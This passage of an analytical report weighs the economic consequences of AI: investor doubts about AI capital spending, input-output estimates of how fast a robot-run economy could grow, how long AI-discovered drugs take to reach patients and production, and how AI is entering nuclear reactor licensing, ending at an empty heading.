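Investors became more doubtful in the autumn of 2026. Herrera (2026) reports in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* that Amazon's shares fell in late October because its AI spending overshadowed growth in its cloud business. Earlier that month, The Straits Times reported that investors were demanding higher returns for lending to the big technology companies.

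A fall in share prices affects a company's funding indirectly. It makes raising money by selling new shares more expensive and can make lenders more cautious. These effects matter much more now that the companies' free cash flow has nearly gone. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan", but smaller firms that depend on borrowing have less financial leeway.

If funding ran out, the stock of AI capital would soon stop growing but would not collapse at once. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five firms will have about $1.4 trillion of AI capital at the end of 2026, and replacing what wears out will cost about $360 billion a year. They could halve their spending and still maintain that stock. If they stopped spending altogether, they would lose about a quarter of it within a year. The track left by bankrupt railway companies lasted for decades, whereas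 a data centre full of old chips soon loses most of its value.

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, a tighter capital supply, with an elasticity of 1 instead of 3, would cut the GDP gain from 32 to 21 percent, and average wages would fall 9 percent instead of rising 10 percent. This assumes that AI keeps automating tasks at the same pace. If investors withdrew because AI had disappointed them, firms would automate less, so the gains and the job losses would both be smaller.

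The immediate danger is a recession. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists consider a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause of the next one, although their most common answer is that it will start in 2029 or later. Losses could spread because many of the firms involved depend on one another. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. The economist Torsten Slok links Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, to about $700 billion of commitments, including some circular financing, in which a supplier helps fund its own customers.

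By early December, investors' doubts had not led the largest data-centre companies to shrink their plans, and they still intended to spend $500 billion more than in 2026. Of the four companies, only Microsoft cut its forecast in October, by $5 billion, because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity.

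## How quickly could automated factories be built?

Companies can raise money for new factories much faster than industry can build them. Builders need steel, machine tools and generators, and the plants that make those things also contain a lot of steel and machinery. A model that treats capital as a single quantity can't show which of these inputs would run short.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a series of four articles, estimates industry by industry how fast an economy could expand if AI and robots did all the work. Damon Binder, a physicist by training and a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, starts by assuming that the AI and robots use only today's production methods.

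### Input-output tables

An input-output table records what every industry buys from every other. The most detailed American tables cover about 400 industries and show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project American steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points, as Binder recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

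The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it makes, now known as the Von Neumann growth rate. Suppose an economy makes only machines and steel:

- Each dollar of machines made in a year takes 50 cents of steel and $1.00 of machines already in place.
- Each dollar of steel made in a year takes $1.20 of machines in place.

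To make $100 of machines a year, this economy needs $50 of steel, and therefore $100 + $60 = $160 of machines in place. If 10 percent of them wear out each year, $16 of the new machines replace old ones and $84 add to the stock. The economy grows by 84 ÷ 160, or 52.5 percent a year.

In the full tables, a similar balance has to hold for every good:

output = amount used up in making other goods + replacement of worn-out capital + g × amount in use as capital

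Here g is the growth rate, and a computer finds the mix of industries that makes it as large as possible.

### Why the rates are so high

Binder adds robots and data centres to the tables, so that each industry has to buy them to replace its workers. At plants' current operating hours, the maximum growth rate is 0.56 a year. This rate compounds continuously, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by 0.56, or 1.2 years, and output rises by 75 percent in a year.

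| How much plants run | Maximum growth rate | Doubling time | Doubling time if robots and computing cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's hours | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Full capacity within today's shifts | 0.72 | 1.0 years | 1.7 years |
| Day and night, with normal stoppages | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of the week, with no stoppages | 1.26 | 0.55 years | 1.0 years |

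An economy that invested all its output at today's capital-output ratio of 3.5 would grow by only 23.6 percent a year. By the same formula, a growth rate of 0.56 needs a ratio of about 1.6, if 8 percent of capital wears out each year. The 3.5 ratio is higher because it includes houses, shops, offices and hospitals, which account for a lot of capital but don't make machines. If the machines-and-steel economy also had restaurants that used $200 of machines, its $100 of new machines would have to maintain a stock of $360, and growth would fall below 18 percent.

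Manufacturing alone uses much less capital relative to its output. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, uses official figures showing that American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of output with $5.4 trillion of capital in 2022, a capital-to-output ratio of about 2.1.

An economy growing at the maximum rate would consist mostly of heavy industry. In Binder's results, construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 percent of output, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent, and basic metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. Robot manufacturing accounts for only 1.4 percent and data centres 0.5 percent. In his shorter article, Binder concludes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. His figures don't really support this, since such a rise lengthens the doubling time at today's hours from 1.2 to 2.1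 years.

He then makes further allowances, each on top of the last:

| Allowance | Doubling time at today's hours | Doubling time with plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing at their expected cost | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
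| People consume part of the growing output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Doubling in three years means growth of about 26 percent a year, slightly below the threshold for explosive growth. These figures also measure physical output, which can grow at a very different rate from real GDP when prices change as much as they would here.

### What a robot costs

Both Binder and Forethought ask how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its price.

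| | Binder | Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the robot | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Value of its work in a year | $260,000 | $240,000 |
| Time to earn back the cost | 6 weeks | 5 months |

Binder multiplies a wage of $30 an hour by all 8,760 hours in a year. Forethought multiplies a manual worker's annual pay of $40,000 by six, because a robot could work three times as many hours and, with AI directing it, do twice as much per hour. Both calculations use today's wages, which would probably fall as the number of robots grew, so they are more accurate for the first robots than for later ones.

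The main disagreement is over the price of humanoid robots. Forethought estimates that a humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000 to produce in 2025. Binder thinks robots cost more than that today because companies make so few of them. He expects mass production to lower the cost, since a robot contains much the same parts as a car. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-size one. These prices are for the robot's body, and Binder accepts that current models may lack the dexterity and intelligence to replace workers. He assumes that advanced AI would solve this.

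Computing adds little to the cost. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply. Binder's central estimate is that it could do the mental work of about 130 people, which comes to roughly $3,300 per worker. *Explosive growth from AI automation* used a similar hardware price but estimated $15,000 per machine worker. Binder's figure is lower because it assumes the chips run around the clock, which is more than four times the 2,000 hours a person works in a year.

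Even if a robot earned back its price in six weeks, the number of robots would take longer than that to double. Forethought points out that today's robot makers use existing factories and spread their cost over perhaps ten years. Makers who wanted to double output every few months would have to pay for new factories almost at once, and building them so fast would be very expensive. Forethought therefore raises its estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years, then lowers it to about a year because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

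### Why the first doubling is slow

No country has the mix of industries that these growth rates require. Binder notes that the United States makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few autonomous robots, and that the machine tools needed to build more robots are also scarce. He makes his simplest estimate of the delay by imagining a fully automated sector that starts from nothing.

1. Investors put a share s of the old economy's output, Y, into the new sector each year. The new sector also reinvests everything it makes, so its capital, K, increases by gK + sY a year.
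2. After t years, K = (sY ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1).
3. Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. With a capital-output ratio of v, this takes capital worth vY.
4. Setting K equal to vY and solving for t gives

t = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + g × v ÷ s)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table uses a capital-output ratio of 3.5.

| Maximum growth rate (g) | 13% of output invested in the new sector | 1% invested | 0.1% invested |
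|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7.4 years | 15.5 years | 23 years |
| 0.56 | 5.0 years | 9.4 years | 13.5 years |
| 0.79 | 3.9 years | 7.1 years | 10 years |

Private investors now spend roughly 13 percent of American GDP on buildings, equipment and housing, which is close to the most they could redirect without cutting consumption. At a growth rate of 0.56, investing a tenth as much delays the first doubling by only about four years, because the new sector soon grows mainly from its own output. But the formula assumes that investors can buy the right goods from the first day, and an economy that makes few machine tools would need time to produce more.

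Binder drops that assumption in a more detailed model, which divides the American economy into 71 industries and has an imaginary planner decide how much each one invests. The planner keeps consumption and net trade at today's level, and no industry can produce more than its existing plant allows. The planner's exact goal matters little, because over a long enough period the quickest way to make a great deal of almost anything is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first, then switch to the goods that are wanted. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey does best to take the motorway even if it isn't the most direct route.

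The machinery and metals industries double within months, because the country makes so little of these goods compared with what rapid growth requires. Construction takes longer. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the important industries because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital. Every industry uses energy, so in the model, utilities are the best single guide to the size of the whole economy.

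| | Electricity doubles | Quadruples | Reaches eight times today's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's plant hours | after 4.3 years | after 6.2 years | after 7.7 years |
| Day and night | after 2.4 years | after 3.8 years | after 4.9 years |

The second doubling takes less than two years in both cases, because by then the country has the machine tools and steelworks it lacked at the start. Free robots would save only about two months on the first doubling at today's hours. Tearing down existing buildings and reusing their parts would save a few months at most, because many of the buildings are housing and people need most of the rest to provide what they already consume.

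### Construction lags and saving

The figures above assume that new plants start work as soon as someone pays for them. Adding a construction lag slows the first doubling considerably. Investing a smaller share of output also slows it considerably, but raising the share above about 70 percent makes no difference because the machinery industries can't expand any faster. The table assumes that plants run day and night.

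| Share of output invested | No lag | Average lag of six months | Average lag of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, first doubling | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 50%, second doubling complete | 4.5 years | 6.6 years | 8.4 years |
| 30%, first doubling | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 30%, second doubling complete | 6.6 years | 8.5 years | more than 10 years |

The most plausible combinations give a first doubling in roughly four to five years. This estimate is based on plants running day and night, so the doubling would take longer with today's operating hours.

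Lags also reduce the growth rate that the economy eventually reaches. If capital takes L years on average to start work, and growth would be g₀ without any lag, then approximately

g = g₀ × e^(−g × L)

With g₀ at 0.79, a six-month lag reduces growth to 0.59. Binder's full calculation gives 0.58.

The average lag between using materials and completing the factory is only about half the building time, because builders use materials throughout construction. For a factory that takes a year to build, the average lag is about six months.

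### Before the robots

Forethought expects AI to transform physical production in three stages, the first of which needs no robots. AI would observe workers through phones and other sensors, advise them in real time and reorganise their firms. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would perform closer to the level of the best (a factor of two), firms would match the best-run firms (a factor of three), and people who had lost office jobs would move into manual work (another factor of two).

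A tenfold gain seems much too high. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces about 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant, and differences in management, research, computing and workers' education explain only about a third of the variation in productivity between plants. Better-directed workers would also soon run out of machines to use. Binder's growth rates imply that today's plants could produce only about twice as much even if they ran every hour of the week.

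In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Forethought puts the initial doubling time at about a year in one place and "a few years" in another. It expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before technical progress halves their cost, so growth would accelerate. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things and double in number within days or weeks. The evidence for this is mostly biological. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This shows that fast reproduction is physically possible, but not that a system that has to make steel or computer chips could reproduce as fast.

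### Real factories and real robots

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which Binder cites as an example of current best practice. He notes that most factories take one to two years, and thinks robot crews working day and night could cut this to three to six months. After the building is finished, it still takes time to get the factory working. Tesla's first Shanghai cars reached customers almost a year after construction began.

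Chip factories take even longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production about three and a half years later, in late 2024. In 2022 it estimated that this factory and a second one beside it would cost $40 billion. The company blamed part of the project's delay on a shortage of skilled workers, and robots could relieve that shortage.

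If all capital took as long to build as that chip factory, the average lag would be about 1.75 years. Under the lag formula, maximum growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.40 per year, which still doubles output every 1.75 years. The lag would slow the transition more. With half of output invested, each extra year of lag adds about three years to the first doubling of electricity, which would then take about eight years. Most buildings are far simpler than a chip factory, so this is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

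Robot production would have to grow much more. By May 2025, manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total, according to Forethought. Binder's model has more than 20 million robots after about four years, so the number would have to double roughly every six months. The world's stock of robots of all kinds most recently took six years to double, while production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years. Epoch AI studied the supply of humanoid parts and thinks production of 5 to 15 million robots a year is plausible by 2030 if demand surges. That would fit the model reasonably well, but it is also a projection.

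Whole countries have never expanded their capital nearly this fast. The fastest growth that the forum post *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* cites for South Korea's capital stock is about 13.2 percent a year, which doubles the stock in less than six years. South Korea could also buy machines from richer countries, whereas in the model the United States makes all its additional machines itself.

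### Different methods, scarce materials and chips

The input-output tables assume that production methods stay as they were in 2017, but an economy that doubled every year would change them. Binder argues that this makes his estimate conservative, because methods designed for robots would be faster. Firms could do without offices and drivers' cabs, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and bring back old methods. If labour were free, American industry could expand more than twice as fast with the methods of 1947 as with those of 2017, because firms have since replaced workers with expensive equipment. Allowing for such changes, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

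His reply is persuasive about the direction of the effect but less persuasive about its size. Anthropic's Claude supplied the minimum costs of building each type of equipment, and no measurements support them.

The tables also assume constant returns, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* traces earlier forecasts of explosive growth to the same assumption. The assumption fails if ore and fuel get harder to extract. Binder tests this by making mines more capital-intensive. Realistic increases in capital intensity, of two to three times for copper and nickel and about 1.5 times for iron, lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil is a more serious problem because building enough capital for a fourfold larger economy would use up most of the remaining oil.

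Replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power would slow growth from 0.79 to 0.50, and replacing them with solar panels and four hours of battery storage would slow it to 0.45, both at costs projected for 2030. Four hours of storage won't power an all-solar grid through the night, so 0.45 is probably too high.

The last article in *The AI Industrial Explosion* proposes much lighter solar panels, made of thin plastic film that needs to last only one year. In about ten days, a grid with these panels, batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines could produce the energy needed to make another like it. Including the factories and construction time, energy supply could double in just over two weeks. Nobody has built such a system, and it relies on solar cells and battery materials that no one yet makes at scale. Expanding it to around 100 terawatts, a few doublings above present world power use,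 would exhaust today's known reserves of iodine and caesium. Iodine can come from seawater at a higher cost, and other designs might not need caesium.

Binder acknowledges that robots and chips could hold back growth more than energy does, because they need longer supply chains. The transition model can't be used to check this, because it has only 71 industries and so groups very different machines together, as if a factory that makes diggers could switch to making the lithography machines that print advanced chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Chips are a small part of the capital that a fast-growing economy needs, but that limits the harm from a shortage only if firms can manage with fewer or older chips.

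### Permits, investors and the last human jobs

Binder expects regulation to slow an automated economy but not stop it, because firms could build one almost anywhere, and rivals would become much richer and better armed than a country that refused. This may be right over several decades, but it is weak evidence about the first ten years. His transition results only cover average lags of up to a year, while large American power lines often take about a decade to go from proposal to operation. Electricity is also the slowest industry to expand in his model.

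The assumption of a planner is harder to justify. The planner knows from the first day that robots will work and that every industry will expand together, whereas a real machine-tool maker has to decide whether to build a second factory without knowing if the boom will last. Binder thinks the pursuit of profit would achieve much of what the planner does, because investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and builders, and rising prices would bring idle plants back into use. Prices would help, but his model has no bankruptcies, hoarding or factories in the wrong place, and he doesn't estimate how much delay these would cause. Bidding would also raise the price of physical goods at first, so households might have to consume less, whereas the planner protects their consumption.

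The model also starts with full automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short, because everyone else could move into the remaining work. The arithmetic is correct, but it again depends on people changing jobs. With fixed production methods, output could not grow at all until they did, and retraining them could easily take longer than the four years it takes electricity output to double in the model.

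Binder also treats slow adoption as a delay of a few years, which matters little if nobody knows whether advanced AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But the difference between four years and fifteen matters a lot to anyone planning power stations or pensions. A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". Binder himself describes full automation as a question about technology rather than economics, and input-output tables can't answer it.

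## What does it take to turn AI drug discoveries into medicines made at scale?

Drug companies already use AI to design molecules, but they still face the slow testing that Benjamin Jones counts among the bottlenecks in research. Satisfying regulators and setting up a plant that makes every batch alike can cause further delays.

### From molecule to approved drug

Researchers usually start with a target, such as a protein that helps cause a disease, and then look for a molecule that acts on it. Getting from a target to a molecule ready for formal safety tests normally takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the AI drug company Insilico Medicine did it in about 18 months for rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis,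 a deadly scarring of the lungs.

Animal tests come next, followed by three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing drug in hundreds or thousands of patients. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated the time, cost and success rate of each step from data for 2000 to 2018. The costs are for a single drug, in 2018 dollars.

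| Step | Months until the next step | Cost | Share of drugs that go on | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 | $12 million | 68% | Watching animals for harm |
| Phase 1 | 17 | $7 million | 60% | Raising doses cautiously |
| Phase 2 | 27 | $21 million | 36% | Finding and treating patients |
| Phase 3 | 26 | $89 million | 66% | Finding and treating many more patients |
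| Review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 16 | $3 million | 88% | Regulators' checks |

These steps take almost ten years in total, including a little over seven after the first human trial. One in eight drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market. Development has taken longer for recent drugs. The health-data company IQVIA (2026) puts the median length of clinical development at 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). IQVIA attributes the increase to slow enrolment, longer trials and longer gaps between trials.

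AI can shorten drug discovery a great deal. It can also help companies find eligible patients, plan the next trial sooner and write the application to the regulator. But a trial that treats patients for a year will still take at least a year. Cutting discovery from four years to 18 months saves two and a half years of a process that takes roughly 14.

### How far AI-designed drugs have got

No drug that AI discovered or designed had FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the biotech company Nimbus discovered and the Japanese company Takeda is developing. Takeda (2026) tested it in two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 patients in 21 countries. After 16 weeks, about 70 percent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with about 30 percent on an older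 pill, apremilast, and 11 to 13 percent on placebo. Serious health problems affected 3 percent of patients on zasocitinib, 1.5 percent on apremilast and under 1 percent on placebo.

Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports that in a third trial, 36.5 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against 13.9 percent on deucravacitinib, a newer rival that works in the same way. The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so the process will have taken about seven years, which is fast. AI's contribution is less clear. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds using both physics simulation and machine learning, and its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug".

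Rentosertib has a stronger claim to the label because AI chose both the target and the molecule, but the evidence for the drug is weaker. Insilico tested it for 12 weeks in 71 patients, divided among three doses and a placebo. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) reports that the volume of air patients could force out of their lungs rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. Each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual cases could account for much of the difference. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists rare side effects, including liver damage.

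Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in its phase 3 trial in September. The trial will follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for a year each, and the official registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results. Insilico first gave the drug to volunteers around the start of 2022, so human testing will have taken nearly eight years by then, after a discovery stage of 18 months. The trial is also fairly small compared with the phase 3 trial of nerandomilast, a conventionally discovered drug for the same disease, which had 1,177 patients in 36 countries, according to AJMC (2025).

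A third candidate, GB-0895, is an antibody for severe asthma that Generate Biomedicines optimised with AI. Its two phase 3 trials need 786 patients each. The first patient received a dose in January 2026, and the company expects enrolment to take about two years, finishing in the first half of 2028. Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

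### Setting up production

While the trials run, engineers work out how to make the drug in bulk. This process development can mean replacing a reaction that works in a flask but would overheat in a large tank. Once a plant is built, the company has to validate it, which often adds a year or so. Validation typically means making at least three full-scale batches in a row that all meet the specification. Regulators usually inspect the plant as well.

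A company that waits for phase 3 results before building manufacturing capacity could lose years of sales, so many companies commit the money earlier. This is risky because, according to Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, 42 percent of drugs that enter phase 3 never reach the market.

Most pills contain small molecules that chemists make through a series of reactions. The equipment is fairly standard, and a plant can switch between products after cleaning. Biological drugs such as antibodies come from living cells, which grow for about two weeks in steel tanks before workers purify the drug. A small change in the process can alter the drug, so a company that moves production to another site needs new evidence that the product is the same.

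The table shows three large plants, two that opened in 2025 and one that Eli Lilly announced that year.

| Plant | Product | Cost | Capacity | Construction began | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Biologics Plant 5, South Korea | Biological drugs for other companies | About $1.5 billion | 180,000 litres | April 2023 | April 2025 |
| Fujifilm, North Carolina | Biological drugs for other companies | $3.2 billion, including an expansion | 160,000 litres, rising to 320,000 in 2028 | Late 2021 | September 2025 |
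| Eli Lilly, Houston | Ingredients for pills, including the obesity drug orforglipron | $6.5 billion | No figure announced | Announced September 2025 | Within five years |

The two biological plants cost similar amounts per litre of tank capacity, roughly $8,000 and $10,000, but Samsung built its plant in two years and Fujifilm took almost four. Samsung had already built four plants nearby and could reuse much of the design, which suggests that a country building many plants would get faster at building them. Lilly's factory makes the simpler kind of drug but is the most expensive, because Lilly hopes to sell its pills to many millions of people.

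Samsung and Fujifilm are contract manufacturers, which make drugs that other companies have developed. A company that rents their capacity doesn't have to wait for a plant to be built, though transferring the manufacturing process and validating it often takes a year or more. In 2025 the American drug maker Regeneron agreed to pay Fujifilm more than $3 billion over ten years for production in North Carolina. But spare capacity can run out. During the boom in obesity drugs, Novo Nordisk paid $11 billion for three existing plants that fill syringes and vials because it could not build its own fast enough.

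### Do trials or plants cost more?

The three phases of trials for one successful drug cost about $117 million, by Sertkaya and colleagues' estimates. The drug's developer also has to recover what it spent on drugs that failed. Dividing the cost of each phase by the chance that a drug entering that phase reaches the market gives $57 million for phase 1, $101 million for phase 2 and $154 million for phase 3. The total is $312 million, or about $400 million at 2026 prices.

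Suppose the drug is an antibody for 100,000 patients, each of whom takes 300 milligrams every four weeks.

1. Each patient needs 3.9 grams a year, so the company has to make 390 kilograms.
2. A plant with 180,000 litres of tanks might get 5 grams from each litre, keep 70 percent after purification and run 15 batches a year. It would then make about 9.5 tonnes.
3. The drug would use about 4 percent of the plant. At Samsung's cost, that share is worth about $60 million.

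In this example, trials cost six or seven times as much as the plant. The two costs would be equal at around 650,000 patients, and the plant would cost more for a drug with several million. A company that built a whole plant for one small drug would spend more on the plant than on trials, which is a good reason to rent. This calculation leaves out the cost of filling syringes, but it also uses a low estimate for trials. Sertkaya and colleagues cite other studies that put the full research cost of a new drug at $314 million to $4.46 billion.

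Pills follow the same pattern. At rentosertib's highest dose of 60 milligrams a day, a patient takes 22 grams a year, so 100,000 patients need 2.2 tonnes, which an existing chemical plant could probably make alongside its other products. Twenty million patients would need 440 tonnes, and the company would have to build a plant closer to Lilly's in Houston.

Long development times also add to the cost of a drug. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that the average research cost of a new drug is $516 million including failures, and $879 million after adding an 11 percent annual return on the money tied up. The wait therefore adds $363 million, about 41 percent of the total.

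### Ten times as many good candidates

In 2025, 79 new drugs reached patients somewhere in the world (Roland, 2026, *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*). If AI supplied ten times as many candidates and the same proportion succeeded, companies would launch 790 drugs a year.

Trials would then cost about $315 billion a year, or about 0.25% of world output. If half the drugs were antibodies like the one above, each year's new drugs would also need about 16 more plants the size of Samsung's, costing roughly $24 billion in total. The world could afford both, and building 16 plants a year would not be extraordinary.

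Patients would be harder to find. Dividing the cost of each phase by its cost per patient, and allowing for failures, gives about 5,300 trial participants for each approved drug. *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* gives similar odds, with 8.5 phase 1 trials, 5.1 phase 2 trials and 1.8 phase 3 trials for each approval. A tenfold increase in approvals would require over four million participants a year. They would need to have the right disease, live near a trial centre and agree to take part, which would limit recruitment even though four million people is a tiny share of humanity. Enrolling enough patients for one new severe asthma drug takes two years, and ten such drugs would compete for the same patients.

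Trials would also need many more centres. Rentosertib's trial averages about seven patients per centre. At that rate, phase 3 alone would need more than 300,000 agreements with centres a year, though one hospital can take part in many trials. Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) counts about 4,600 trials that companies finished in a year, many of them testing drugs already on sale. AI could do much of the paperwork, and robots might eventually do some of the nursing. Until then, hospitals would need many more doctors and nurses, who take years to train.

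### Could AI reduce what each drug needs?

Better drug candidates would mean fewer wasted trials. Roland reports that 75 percent of AI-assisted drugs at small companies passed phase 1 in the latest three-year period, substantially more than comparable drugs developed without AI. In phase 2 the AI-assisted drugs did no better than the others, and too few have finished phase 3 to compare. The sample is small, and industry-wide success rates have not changed.

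This pattern makes sense because in most of these programmes, AI designed a molecule for a target that biologists already knew. A better-designed molecule is more likely to be safe, which is what phase 1 tests, but it can't help much if the target turns out not to matter in the disease. Companies usually discover that in phase 2. Higher success rates also save less money in phase 1 than in any other phase.

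| Change in success rates | Trial spending per approved drug (2018 dollars) | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $312 million | |
| Phase 1 rises from 60% to 75% | $301 million | 4% |
| Phase 2 doubles to 72% | $233 million | 25% |
| Phase 3 rises from 66% to 90% | $227 million | 27% |
| All three | $166 million | 47% |
| No drug ever fails | $117 million | 62% |

Even if AI achieved all three improvements, a tenfold rise in new drugs would still require more than five times as much spending on trials. Companies would also need to make each trial smaller or shorter.

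More effective drugs could in principle be tested in smaller trials, because the number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of its size. A drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many. The difference between zasocitinib and placebo was so large that a few dozen patients would have been enough to show it. Takeda enrolled 1,801 in its first two phase 3 trials partly because regulators also want evidence of safety. International guidelines for long-term medicines call for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug, at least 100 of them for a year. Before regulators could relax those numbers, AI would have to predict rare side effects reliably, and regulators would need years of correct predictions to trust it. Faster enrolment is a more immediate prospect, and in 2025 the IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D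 metrics* called it the largest opportunity to shorten trials.

Plants could also become smaller. In continuous manufacturing, ingredients flow through connected equipment without stopping, whereas most drug plants still make one batch at a time. In a 2011 design study, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that a continuous plant for tablets would need 20 to 76 percent less capital than a batch plant. For the antibody above, halving the cost of the plant would save about $30 million, less than a tenth of the trial spending. Halving the plant's cost would matter far more for a pill that tens of millions of people take, since half the price of Lilly's Houston plant would pay for the trials of about eight average drugs, including failures.

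## What does it take to turn a new reactor design into power plants?

Like a new drug, a new nuclear reactor needs a regulator's approval before commercial use. But while testing a typical drug costs more than building the plant that makes it, building a reactor costs far more than designing one. The American developer NuScale says it spent over $500 million and two million working hours preparing the application for its first design. The two newest reactors in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion to build. AI that designed reactors for free would save little directly, but it could save much more if its designs were easier to build.

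### From a design to a licence

Designers first decide how the reactor will produce heat and carry it away, then specify the pumps, pipes, buildings and controls around it. Safety analysts work out what would happen if a pipe burst or the site lost power. The developer submits this analysis to a regulator, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the United States. Engineers also have to produce drawings detailed enough for welders and electricians to work from, and they often haven't finished these when the regulator grants the licence.

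Vogtle's new reactors are AP1000s, a 1.1-gigawatt design from Westinghouse. In an emergency, gravity and natural circulation cool the fuel, so the design needs fewer pumps and pipes than older ones. Westinghouse applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for approval in March 2002 and received it in 2006 (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025, *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience*). In 2011, the commission approved the version that Vogtle used.

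So far, AI helps mostly with documents. NuScale says its AI tools cut the time its engineers spend on research by 80 percent (Scott, August 2026, *NuScale Power (NYSE: SMR) Deploys Nuclear-Specific AI Tools*). Idaho National Laboratory (2025) announced a project with Microsoft to use AI to generate the safety analysis reports that developers submit to regulators.

In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that AI had turned a safety analysis into licensing documents. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that the tool took about a day to write a 208-page chapter that would normally take a team four to six weeks. An expert judged the chapter about as good as a first draft. The department's next steps include a tool for finding and resolving discrepancies, and that work could take up some of the time saved.

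The NRC is using AI too. In a March article, its chief data officer, Basia Sall, said the agency was taking "small steps" (FedScoop, *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests*, 2026). By June she was saying that AI had shortened reviews, by months according to *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026). *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026), a presentation, estimates that an AI-assisted process could make reviews 65 percent shorter and save up to 77 percent of the labour.

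Some of the gains don't require AI. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) finds that better management and reviewing several parts of an application at once had already shortened construction permit reviews by up to eight months. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), an October 2026 rule lets developers reuse test data from government demonstration reactors, but they must still identify any differences that could affect safety.

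Builders have also started to use AI. In July 2025 Westinghouse and Google announced a trial in which AI planned construction work for AP1000 modules, the large prefabricated sections of the plant. Better planning can keep crews from waiting for one another, but it can't solve a shortage of parts or trained welders.

### Overnight cost and interest

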